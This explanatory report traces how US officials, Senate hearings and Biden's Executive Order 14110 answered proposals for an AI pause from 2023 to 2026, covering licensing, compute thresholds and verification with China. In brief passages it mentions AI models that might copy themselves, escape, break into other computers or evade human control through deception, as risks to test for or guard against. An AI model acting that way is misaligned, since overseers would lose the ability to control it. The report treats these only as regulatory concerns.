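# How the United States government has responded to proposals for an international AI pause, 2023–2026

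## The kinds of limit proposed and who in the US government can answer

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. Since then the United States government has received repeated requests to limit or halt the most advanced AI development, usually together with other countries. By September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies had made their own commitments toward a slowdown, and experts assessed these in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). The requests vary in whom they would bind and on what terms, and the officials who receive them have quite different powers to respond.

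All of them concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies train these models by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Much of the worry about them arises because nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that developers can neither give a model a chosen goal by editing its weights nor say with certainty why it acted as it did. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants development halted. They think that if the same methods produce superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, people could permanently lose control of it,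 and extinction would be a plausible result. They also list dangers that would worry people who find this far-fetched, including engineered pathogens, cyberattacks and mass unemployment. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more, supposing that AI comes to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues concede that their own plan would forgo useful AI, give up the American technological lead and hurt industry and financial markets.

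### What a pause is

A pause halts the training of AI models above some level of capability or computing power, for a set time or until conditions are met. Proposals often set the limit in computing power because regulators can count arithmetic operations more easily than they can measure danger. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs alone. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times the computing power this ceiling would allow.

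A ceiling on computing power may not amount to a pause. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that models would keep improving under such a cap, even one set below what companies commonly use, because training data and algorithms would also improve. Scher and colleagues see the same problem and try to address it by restricting some AI research as well, which is a much more intrusive thing to ask of a government.

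Proposals take three legal forms. The first is a voluntary pause by companies. For example, four laboratories might announce that none of them will begin a training run above 10^27 operations before July. Any of the four could drop the pause, and it would not bind other laboratories. The second is a national law, such as an act of Congress forbidding anyone in the United States to train above that level without a licence. It would bind all American developers but none in China. The third is an agreement between states. For example, the United States and China might each undertake to enforce the same ceiling at home and to admit the other's inspectors. Of the three, only an agreement between states would place obligations on a rival country's developers.

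A pause can be unilateral or conditional whatever its legal form. A unilateral pause is one that a single country or company adopts regardless of what others do. A conditional pause takes effect, or stays in effect, only if named rivals also stop. The invented licensing law would be unilateral if it came into force on 1 January regardless of events abroad. It would be conditional if it came into force only once the president certified that China had imposed the same ceiling, and lapsed when the president withdrew the certificate.

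Many people who ask for a pause do not want the United States to pause alone. PauseAI, a campaign group, seeks a treaty because it does not expect countries or companies to give up a competitive advantage while others carry on. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States, stopping alone, might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think a deal between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years. In a post on 6 December 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also opposed a pause by the American industry unless it was part of a global one that included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but said "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

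A conditional pause, unlike a unilateral one, requires each side to know whether the other has stopped. Most of the mechanisms in the plan by Scher and colleagues are for checking this. Governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones as factories produce them, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 high-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access. Scher and colleagues say the political will for the plan does not yet exist.

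The word "conditional" has another meaning in this debate, which can mislead. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty". According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*, its trigger is a finding by AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, that the risks have become unacceptable. A conditional pause as defined above depends instead on what rivals do.

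A pause also needs some way to end. Finke examined arms control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found that none sets criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly cover what happens when one state wants to leave. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Finke suggests four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Signatories would then have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

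### Who can answer, and with what force

US officials most often answer in speeches, interviews or posts, which have no legal force. Any stronger answer requires a legal instrument.

A president can act quickly and alone through an executive order, a written directive that usually tells federal agencies what to do. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a guide from the Congressional Research Service (Congress's own research office), explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. Telling agencies how to evaluate or buy AI is well within a president's control of the executive branch, but that control does not as clearly extend to ordering a private company to stop a training run. In 1952, the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's order to seize the country's steel mills because neither the Constitution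 nor Congress had given him that power. A later president can generally revoke an order, and Congress can cancel the effect of one that relies on delegated power.

The president can make agreements with other governments in several ways besides treaties. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, reports estimates that more than 90% of American international agreements are executive agreements, which bind the country under international law without going to the Senate for its consent as treaties do. Some rest on legislation passed by both houses of Congress, as the North American Free Trade Agreement did, and some on an earlier treaty. Others rest only on the president's own constitutional powers, and these are legally the weakest if Congress objects.

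Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 votes if all hundred take part. The Senate can attach conditions to its consent, which the president must accept before ratifying the treaty. In a full vote, 34 senators could therefore block a pause treaty that the president had negotiated.

If an AI pause counted as arms control, a president mostly could not avoid that vote by calling it an executive agreement. Mulligan notes that presidents have traditionally made arms control commitments by treaty, and that a 1961 statute generally bars them from limiting American forces or armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. It is an open question whether a ceiling on AI training would count as a limit on armaments. One precedent looks much like a temporary pause between rivals. In 1972 the United States and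 the Soviet Union made a five-year interim agreement on offensive nuclear weapons while they negotiated something permanent, and it went through both houses of Congress as legislation instead of through the Senate as a treaty.

Governments can also make non-binding instruments, or political commitments, which have no legal force but can still carry moral and political weight, as the 1975 Helsinki Accords between the Cold War blocs did. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI among those that the State Department has published, all of them made on the president's authority alone. Since 2023 the department has had to report significant non-binding instruments to Congress, though the law exempts those made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence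 agencies. According to *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, nearly a third of the 311 agreements and instruments that the department reported between October 2023 and March 2025 had missed a deadline. An understanding on AI with a foreign government could therefore be in place for some months before Congress saw the text.

Congress has the strongest domestic tool, which is legislation. A bill becomes law when both houses pass the same text and the president signs it, or when two thirds of each house override a veto. A later president cannot repeal a law alone, so a pause set by law would be much more durable than one set by executive order. But laws are hard to pass. The Congressional Research Service's *Bills, Resolutions, Nominations, and Treaties* (2025) notes that bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, while a treaty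 can wait before the Senate indefinitely. Any AI bill from 2025 or 2026 that has not passed by early January 2027 has to be reintroduced.

Members of Congress can also answer in ways that look official but change no law. A joint resolution works like a bill, but a concurrent resolution (both houses) or a simple resolution (one house) does not make law, and legislators often use one to record an opinion. In 1969 the Senate resolved that presidents could not commit the country to defend another state without action by Congress, but Mulligan says the resolution had no legal effect. In a hearing, a committee questions witnesses in public and puts their answers on the record. This can prepare the way for a bill, but it does not require anyone to change what they do.

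An advisory commission can only recommend. Critics complain that such commissions are expensive and that Congress can simply ignore them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026). The most relevant one here is the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in October 2000. Under its *Charter*, the Republican and Democratic leaders in each house choose three members apiece, twelve in all. The commission holds hearings and sends Congress an annual report with recommendations for Congress or the president. When it proposes a national AI programme or opposes a limit, its position becomes government policy only if someone with the power to do so adopts it.

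### Three kinds of answer

An official who receives a proposal to limit frontier AI can refuse it, support it, or offer something weaker in its place. The weaker substitute can be hard to distinguish from support, because officials often say they share the concern about dangerous AI and then announce a reporting rule or a testing programme. A measure is a substitute if a company could comply in full and still start its next, larger training run on schedule. A rule that only requires developers to tell the government about every run above 10^26 operations is therefore a substitute, while a licensing law that lets officials refuse permission is support for a limit. A ceiling on computing power counts as support only if it is lower than the runs that companies are planning would need.

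A substitute measure may be good policy even though it is not the pause that was proposed. Someone might reasonably think that testing does more good than a pause, or that a government has to be able to see what companies are training before it can sensibly stop any of it.

Both the kind of answer and its legal force matter. A senator who endorses a pause at a hearing supports it, but the endorsement has no legal force. If a president instead signs an order on testing as a substitute for a pause, agencies must carry out the order until a successor revokes it.

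In most of their statements on the subject, US officials have responded to the idea of a unilateral pause, even when the proposal was for a conditional one.

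## 2023: the pause letter and the Senate hearings

The first pause proposal to draw a response from the US government was an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month, and no more capable system was available to the public. The letter called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium.

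Most AI work could have continued under these terms. The signatories wanted laboratories to spend the time making existing systems more accurate, easier to interpret and more trustworthy. They also wanted laboratories and independent experts to write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders and strict enough to make a system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They asked governments to create regulators for AI, track large pools of computing power, make developers liable for harm and pay for safety research, among other measures. As precedent, they cited human cloning and other technologies that societies had already held back. OpenAI had written that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and might need to agree to limit how fast computing power grew. The signatories quoted this statement and said that point had come.

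The pause letter gave no measure of "more powerful than GPT-4", did not explain who would verify the pause or how, and did not mention China. The phrase "all key actors" implies that foreign laboratories would stop too, which is close to a conditional pause. But a government moratorium normally binds only companies within that government's reach, so an American official had some grounds for reading the letter as a request for the United States to stop alone.

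### The first official replies

The letter reached the press about a week after its date. On 30 March, a reporter raised it with Karine Jean-Pierre, President Biden's press secretary, and asked whether the administration would regulate AI (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). She replied that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles from October 2022, already addressed a number of the concerns. She added that a "comprehensive process" was under way to coordinate the federal approach, and that she had nothing to announce. The reporter then quoted an expert at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who wanted an indefinite pause and expected everyone on Earth to die without one. The room laughed, and Jean-Pierre returned to the comprehensive process without taking a position on a pause of any length.

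Biden spoke about AI five days later, at a meeting with his science advisers. He said technology companies have a responsibility to make sure their products are safe before making them public (Biden 2023, *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*). When a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous, he said, "It remains to be seen. It could be." He did not mention the letter. His principle concerned the release of products, so a company could follow it and still train larger models in private. It was a substitute for a pause, and he had not yet backed it with any legal instrument.

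General Paul Nakasone, the head of US Cyber Command, was blunter when he spoke to a House Armed Services subcommittee on the same day as Jean-Pierre's briefing. He warned against pausing, described the American advantage over China in AI as "tenuous," and thought it would weaken if private companies stopped developing their systems, according to MeriTalk's *Cyber Command Chief*.

John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave the best-known version of the objection on 3 May at a conference in Baltimore. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* (2023) quotes him as saying, "if we stop, guess who's not going to stop: potential adversaries overseas." He presented this as his personal view. He also suggested that a global halt would be virtually impossible, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development* (2023), which is a separate objection to an international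 pause rather than a unilateral one. Three weeks later he told a conference in St. Louis that pausing risked handing dominance in AI to China or Russia, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (2023).

Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, also spoke at the Baltimore conference. He was sure that a six-month pause would cost the United States its leadership. But he also said that clean data and a dashboard would satisfy the vast majority of the demand for AI he heard inside the department. If he was right, six months without a successor to GPT-4 would have done little immediate harm to military operations, and his worry must have been about who would lead the field later. According to DefenseScoop, he was "scared to death" of generative AI because he feared people would trust it too much. He said he did not fear a machine takeover.

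None of these officers could have granted or refused the letter's request. Sherman ran the department's information technology and had no authority over what private laboratories trained.

### 19 April: the Armed Services subcommittee

The cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee examined the pause in more detail at a hearing on military uses of AI. Joe Manchin, then a Democrat from West Virginia, chaired it. The witnesses were Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon; Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data software to the military; and Josh Lospinoso, chief executive of Shift5, which works on the cybersecurity of weapons. Palantir and Shift5 both stood to gain if the Pentagon bought AI faster.

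Before asking the witnesses for their views, the senior Republican, Mike Rounds of South Dakota, gave his own. According to the transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he thought a pause would be a greater risk to the United States than the dangers the signatories described, because rivals would leap ahead while Americans waited. He then asked whether anyone could expect competitors to pause too, and what would happen if the United States slowed down while Congress worked on policy and the rest of the world carried on.

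Matheny called it "close to impossible" to broker a verifiable international agreement to stop AI development. He preferred to delay China's progress through the export controls of October 2022, which restricted sales of advanced AI chips. He also doubted that democracies would know how to use the time a pause gave them. Sankar asked what would be different "in five months and 29 days", apart from the advantage handed to the adversary. Lospinoso called a pause impracticable and predicted that adversaries would keep developing AI while the United States gave up its influence over the technology's ethics.

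All three nonetheless wanted some regulation. Matheny went furthest, asking for a licensing regime for large models and a ban on freely sharing the most capable ones. He also wanted the government to make companies report large computing clusters and training runs under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Biden administration took up the reporting idea in its executive order six months later.

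Rounds also said that in the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, drones had chosen their own targets without a human order. This was a good argument for military research on AI, but it did not count against the letter, which had asked for a halt only to the training of general models more powerful than GPT-4.

Matheny also volunteered an argument for a pause. When Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, asked what kept the witnesses awake at night, Matheny said he feared new cyber and biological weapons made with AI models that were stolen from the United States or built with American chips and equipment. He thought the best reason to pause was that American laboratories needed to improve their security before adversaries stole what they were building. Schmitt did not pursue the point. A little later he concluded that "there is not going to be a pause" and that Americans could only choose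 whether to lead.

### 16 May: licences, inspectors and a moratorium

Four weeks later the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law heard from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had signed the pause letter. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican.

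Far more of the session dealt with licensing than with pausing. The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), records a fairly complete proposal from Altman for an agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass specified tests before deployment, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape, and independent auditors would check the results. When Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked how the law should decide which models to cover, Altman said that a threshold based on computing power would be easiest, but that he preferred one based on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help to create new biological agents.

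Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, liked the idea of an agency that licenses AI and compared it to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence. Marcus agreed that an agency should issue licences. Montgomery opposed a new agency and said IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk, though she conceded that some tools might need a licence. Marcus warned that large companies might gain control of their regulator and use its rules to keep smaller rivals out. Hawley thought this happened to most agencies, and wanted a law that would let people harmed by AI sue.

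Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, pointed out that an American licensing agency would have no power over foreign developers. Marcus favoured an international agency. Altman cited as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. He granted that the idea sounded naive, but thought it workable because few companies make competitive AI chips and the United States has power over them, so it could set standards that other countries would have to accept. Graham told him that any such system would fail without "the China part". Altman replied that it need not be a world organisation as long as its controls had global effect. Blumenthal was less hopeful about regulators in general, and listed the IAEA among agencies with more failures than successes.

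Hawley raised the pause late in the hearing. He listed the harms that senators had discussed, from lost jobs to manipulated elections, and asked each witness whether the call for a six-month moratorium was right. Marcus had signed the letter "spiritually, not literally". He wanted to hold back deployment. He suggested that a company might release a model to a million or ten million people, but should not go to 100 million without outside review. Research could continue in the meantime, so American laboratories would keep pace with foreign rivals. This proposal answers the worry about China and would limit the harm that faulty or manipulative products do to the public, but it does nothing about a model that is dangerous before release or one that is stolen.

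Altman rejected what he called a "calendar-clock pause" because, he said, nobody would know after six months whether to pause for another six. He thought developers should stop when a model failed a safety standard, and he expected that they would one day need to. He also told Hawley that OpenAI, the leading laboratory, was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. This makes it harder to believe that a six-month pause would have done much harm, at least to OpenAI. Altman's objection to the lack of an end point is stronger, because the signatories had said what laboratories should do during the pause but not what would happen if the protocols were unfinished when it ended.

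Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Hawley asked whether one would help people develop safety standards, and she replied only that safety protocols should be a priority. Of the senators who discussed a pause, Hawley showed the most interest. The Democrats who did so were dismissive. "The world won't wait," Blumenthal said, and he compared a complete stop to burying one's head in the sand. Cory Booker of New Jersey pointed out that no body existed to enforce a pause. "Nobody's pausing," he said. Marcus agreed that a pause was unrealistic and said he had signed the letter to draw attention to the problem.

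### 25 July: three scientists and no pause

Two of the three witnesses at the subcommittee's next major hearing on advanced AI had signed the letter. They were Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI. The third witness, Dario Amodei, had not signed it.

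Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might allow many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He asked for a secure supply chain for chips and models, a testing and auditing regime for powerful new models, and money for research on measuring what models can do. Bengio wanted nationally and internationally coordinated regulation, much more safety research, and work on defences in case someone's AI escaped control. Russell proposed requiring developers to build in a kill switch that would operate if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. He also proposed that regulators recall any product that broke the rules.

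Four months after the letter, two of its most prominent signatories proposed permanent rules to the Senate, and a fixed halt was not among their main requests. Permanent rules could be stricter than a six-month pause, depending on whether officials could refuse permission to train a model or could act only after a company had built one.

### What senators did with the idea

Blumenthal and Hawley took up the licensing proposal in a one-page framework for a law, published on 8 September 2023. Companies would need a licence from an independent oversight body to develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for risky uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a developer would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents. People harmed by AI could sue, and developers could not claim the immunity that internet platforms have for what their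 users post.

A licensing body with the power to refuse licenses would have had more control over frontier AI than anything the White House had suggested. But the two senators' one-page proposal did not specify whether the body could stop a training run or only a release. They also proposed export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and chips from China and Russia. They did not mention an agreement with either country, so their plan would have limited American developers regardless of what China did. The Senate never voted on the plan, and the two senators returned to licensing and testing in bills during the next Congress.

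Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Democratic majority leader, held nine closed meetings with outside experts between September and December 2023, which he called AI Insight Forums. Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta attended the first, and Schumer said afterwards that every guest had raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI. The eighth, on 6 December, was about "doomsday scenarios". Bengio and Russell took part, as did Malo Bourgon, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who thinks such fears are exaggerated. The ninth, on national security, took place the same day. Participants published written statements, but unlike the April and May hearings, the forums have no public transcript of what senators said about catastrophic risk.

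The forums led to a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, which Schumer published on 15 May 2024 with Rounds, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Todd Young of Indiana. The four senators called for federal spending on AI outside defence to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. They took the figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an earlier advisory body on which Matheny had served. They asked Senate committees to consider a long list of subjects, including testing, but did not propose a pause or a licensing agency. Like the forums, the roadmap had no legal force. Fourteen months after the pause letter, the Senate's leaders were proposing to fund faster AI development by laboratories and others, though committees remained free to write stricter laws.

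### Would a pause let China catch up?

Opponents of the pause in 2023 gave many reasons, but they kept returning to the argument that China would not stop. Sherman made this argument in only one sentence, and it deserves a fuller explanation.

AI will matter enormously to military power, and Rounds expected it to be the deciding factor in all future competition between great powers. The American lead is thin, so it would be easy to lose, and it may be hard to regain because each generation of models can help engineers build the next. The Chinese government, which wants to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, as Matheny reminded the April hearing, would have every reason to use the time a pause gave it. Sankar told the same hearing that Chinese officials had already said generative AI must display socialist characteristics and must not help to overthrow the state, and he did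 not want such models to become the world's standard. The argument also applies if advanced AI is dangerous, as the signatories feared, because a pause by the more careful country would leave the less careful one in front and the danger would remain.

This objection is strong against a long unilateral pause, but its force against a short one depends on the size of the lead and how quickly a follower closes the gap. If the American lead in 2023 was close to the six months that Scher and colleagues later estimated, which is uncertain, a six-month halt would have used up nearly all of it.

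That calculation assumes that Chinese laboratories would progress as fast without American models ahead of them as with them. Matheny's fear about theft gives a reason to doubt this, because rivals who steal models or copy the methods behind them have less to take when the leader stops. On this view, a pause would also have slowed China, though nobody at the hearing tried to estimate by how much. Lospinoso added that guarding a model only delays rivals, because the knowledge gets out eventually. So China would probably have gained on the United States during a pause, but perhaps by less than a month for each month of it.

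None of this counts against a conditional pause in the same way. The possibilities look like this:

| | China also stops | China openly carries on | China agrees, then trains in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The US pauses unilaterally** | Neither side gains | The US loses ground until its pause ends | Much the same, since the US is not watching for it |
| **The US pauses only if China does** | Neither side gains | No pause, so the US loses no ground | The US loses ground until it finds out |

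Sherman described the loss in the middle column of the upper row. That loss disappears in the lower row, because American laboratories remain free to continue if China refuses to pause. Someone certain that China would refuse can therefore still support an offer to pause together. Making the offer would take some diplomatic effort, and it might reduce investment somewhat if companies expected a deal. "China will not stop" is a reason to think that a conditional pause would never begin, but it does not show that proposing one would be dangerous.

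The better rejoinder, which Matheny made at the April hearing, concerns the last column. If nobody can verify an agreement, the United States could honour it while China trained in secret. He had explained part of the difficulty in his opening statement, saying that AI lacks the "conventional intelligence signatures" that would allow analysts to distinguish benign from malicious use. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, but a data centre running a forbidden training job may look, from outside, much like one doing permitted work.

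The loss from cheating then depends on how long it goes undetected. Suppose that two countries agree to a pause of *T* months and that inspectors need *d* months to discover a secret training run. If the United States resumes work as soon as they discover the run, it loses at most *d* months of progress, or *T* months if the pause ends first. In the six-month pause the letter proposed, inspectors who needed six months to find a violation would have been no use, and governments could hardly have set up an inspectorate in that time. In a five-year pause, the same inspectors would limit the loss to about a tenth of the period. Verification is therefore far more useful in a long pause than in a short one. But this calculation assumes that every month of progress matters equally. If a few months of secret work could produce a decisive weapon, or an AI that greatly speeds up further research, even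 quick detection might come too late.

How quickly violations can be detected is partly a technical question, and some of Matheny's own recommendations could help. He wanted companies to report large computing clusters, intelligence agencies to collect much more on rivals' computing infrastructure, and exporters to sell chips that could be slowed down remotely. He also wanted research on controls built into AI chips to prevent anyone from developing a large model without safeguards, an idea he called a "moonshot". He wanted to keep the technology from adversaries, but the same tools would help two governments check on each other. Altman's argument for an IAEA-like system rested on similar facts about who makes the chips. "Close to impossible" may well have been a fair judgement of what inspectors could do in April 2023, but it is a weaker guide to what they could do after some years of work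 on the problem. Nobody in the Senate proposed such work for the purpose of a joint pause.

Some of the obstacles were also on the American side. China would want to verify that American laboratories had stopped, so it would ask for access to data centres in the United States, some of which handle sensitive government work. Export controls slow China down, as Matheny hoped, but they may give Chinese companies a reason to hide their chips, and may lead the Chinese government to suspect that any pause Washington offers is meant to preserve the American lead.

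The witnesses in April and May offered predictions about whether China would agree to stop, but very little evidence. The closest thing to evidence was Sankar's remark about Chinese rules for generative AI. He meant it as a warning about Chinese models, but it also suggests that the Chinese government will restrain its own developers when it sees its political control at risk, even if that slows them down. It could probably enforce a limit on training too, but its rules on political content do not show that it would want one.

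## The Biden administration's alternative to a pause, 2023 to January 2025

While senators questioned witnesses about the pause letter, the White House was negotiating with the companies whose training the signatories wanted to pause. On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced that seven of them had made voluntary safety commitments. Over the next eighteen months he issued an executive order, agreed to several international statements and tightened export controls. Some of these measures addressed dangers that worried the signatories, but none required anyone to stop training a model.

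### The company commitments of July 2023

The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the privacy group EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). They promised to test models before releasing them, share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased model weights from theft, help outsiders report flaws, and develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images. Part of the testing would be red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It would cover biological and cyber risks, and independent experts would do some of it, as the law firm WilmerHale explained in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023).

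The companies promised pre-release testing only for models more powerful overall than any then on the market, and they named GPT-4 as one of those existing models. The pause letter had set almost the same threshold, but it called for a six-month halt to training such models. The companies' last commitment was to develop and deploy frontier systems that would help with society's greatest challenges, so to some extent they had promised the White House that they would continue development.

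No law enforced the companies' commitments. The text, as reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023), called them "an important first step", and the companies meant them to last until regulations covered the same ground. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could perhaps have pursued a company that openly broke its commitments. A harder problem was that the companies had not said what they would do if a test went badly. Altman had told the Senate in May that developers should stop when a model failed a safety standard, but the commitments did not set one.

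Eight more companies joined in September, including Palantir, whose chief technology officer had argued against a pause at the April hearing. Joining was consistent with his position.

### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), a much longer document that did include some binding requirements. Most of it covers subjects outside the pause debate, such as civil rights, consumer protection and the hiring of AI specialists by federal agencies. Biden gave two reasons for acting that are in tension. He wanted agencies to understand and reduce the risks of AI systems before anyone used them, and he thought the speed of progress "compels the United States to lead".

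Section 4.2 of Biden's executive order, which dealt with frontier AI, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require certain companies to report to the government on their most powerful models. The stated aim was to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, as Jason Matheny of RAND had recommended in April. The act allows a president to demand information from businesses and makes it an offence to wilfully refuse. The White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun to use this power.

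The Defense Production Act was a reasonable basis for demanding information from companies but a much weaker one for forbidding them to train a model. The courts could have struck down an order to stop a training run, as the Supreme Court struck down Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Some critics objected even to the reporting requirement, because they thought Congress had written the law to secure supplies in an emergency and Biden was using it to regulate an industry.

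The duty to report fell on companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". Under the order's definition this was a model with at least tens of billions of parameters (mostly weights), trained on broad data and usable for many purposes. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performed well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples of such risks:

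- making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, across many targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception.

The last of these was close to the fear that led many of the letter's signatories to sign. A model still met the definition if the company added safeguards to the version it sold, because the definition depended on what the underlying model could do.

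Each company had to report any current or planned training of such models, including how it protected the process from attackers. It also had to report who held the finished weights and how it guarded them, which was relevant to Matheny's fear that foreign states would steal American models. Finally, it had to share the results of red-team tests based on guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, was to write.

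Until that guidance existed, a company had to report the results of any tests it had run on whether a model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. Because the requirement covered only tests that a company "has conducted," one that had run none would have had no results to report during that period, although it would still have had to disclose the training itself.

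### What the thresholds covered

Biden set provisional reporting thresholds based on computing power, to apply until the Commerce Department defined replacements. Developers had to report any model trained using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, because a much smaller model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. Owners also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster whose machines were in one data centre, were connected at more than 100 gigabits a second and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second.

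A cluster at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would need at least 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the other general threshold of 10^26 operations. Real training takes longer because it never keeps every chip at its theoretical maximum. At 40% of the maximum, the same run would take about 29 days. A cluster of this size needs between 50,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading AI chip of 2023, depending on how precisely the chips do their arithmetic.

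The table gives the time that one such cluster, at full speed, would need to reach the levels that matter in this debate.

| Operations | What the level is | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Order 14110: report a biological model | 17 minutes |
| 10^24 | Ceiling on training that Scher and colleagues propose | 2.8 hours |
| 10^25 | Threshold that Anthropic has recommended to regulators since June 2026 | 28 hours |
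| 10^26 | Order 14110: report any model | 11.6 days |

A developer with a cluster half the reportable size could still reach 10^26 operations in a little over three weeks, and would have to report the model but not the cluster. Officials could learn from the register of clusters who was able to train a very large model, and from the model reports who was training one or planning to.

The order did not limit the size of training runs. A company could report a planned run of 10^27 operations, describe its security measures and begin on schedule. If its tests showed that a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company had to report the result and what it had done in response, but the order gave officials no new power to stop the release.

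The reporting threshold was also far above the computing power used to train the models then in use. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4. By that estimate, a developer could have used nearly five times as much computing power, well beyond what the pause letter would have allowed, without reporting the model. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about one twenty-fifth of the threshold amount. The first public models above the threshold of 10^26 operations probably arrived in early 2025, after Biden had left office. While the order was in force, the model threshold must therefore have been useful mainly for the notice it gave of planned training runs.

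Finke's objection to fixed caps, that better algorithms weaken them, also applies to the 2023 reporting threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If the 2023 threshold had stayed in force, Anthropic would not have had to report most of its 2026 models. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the company had been advising regulators since June 2026 to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains models more efficiently.

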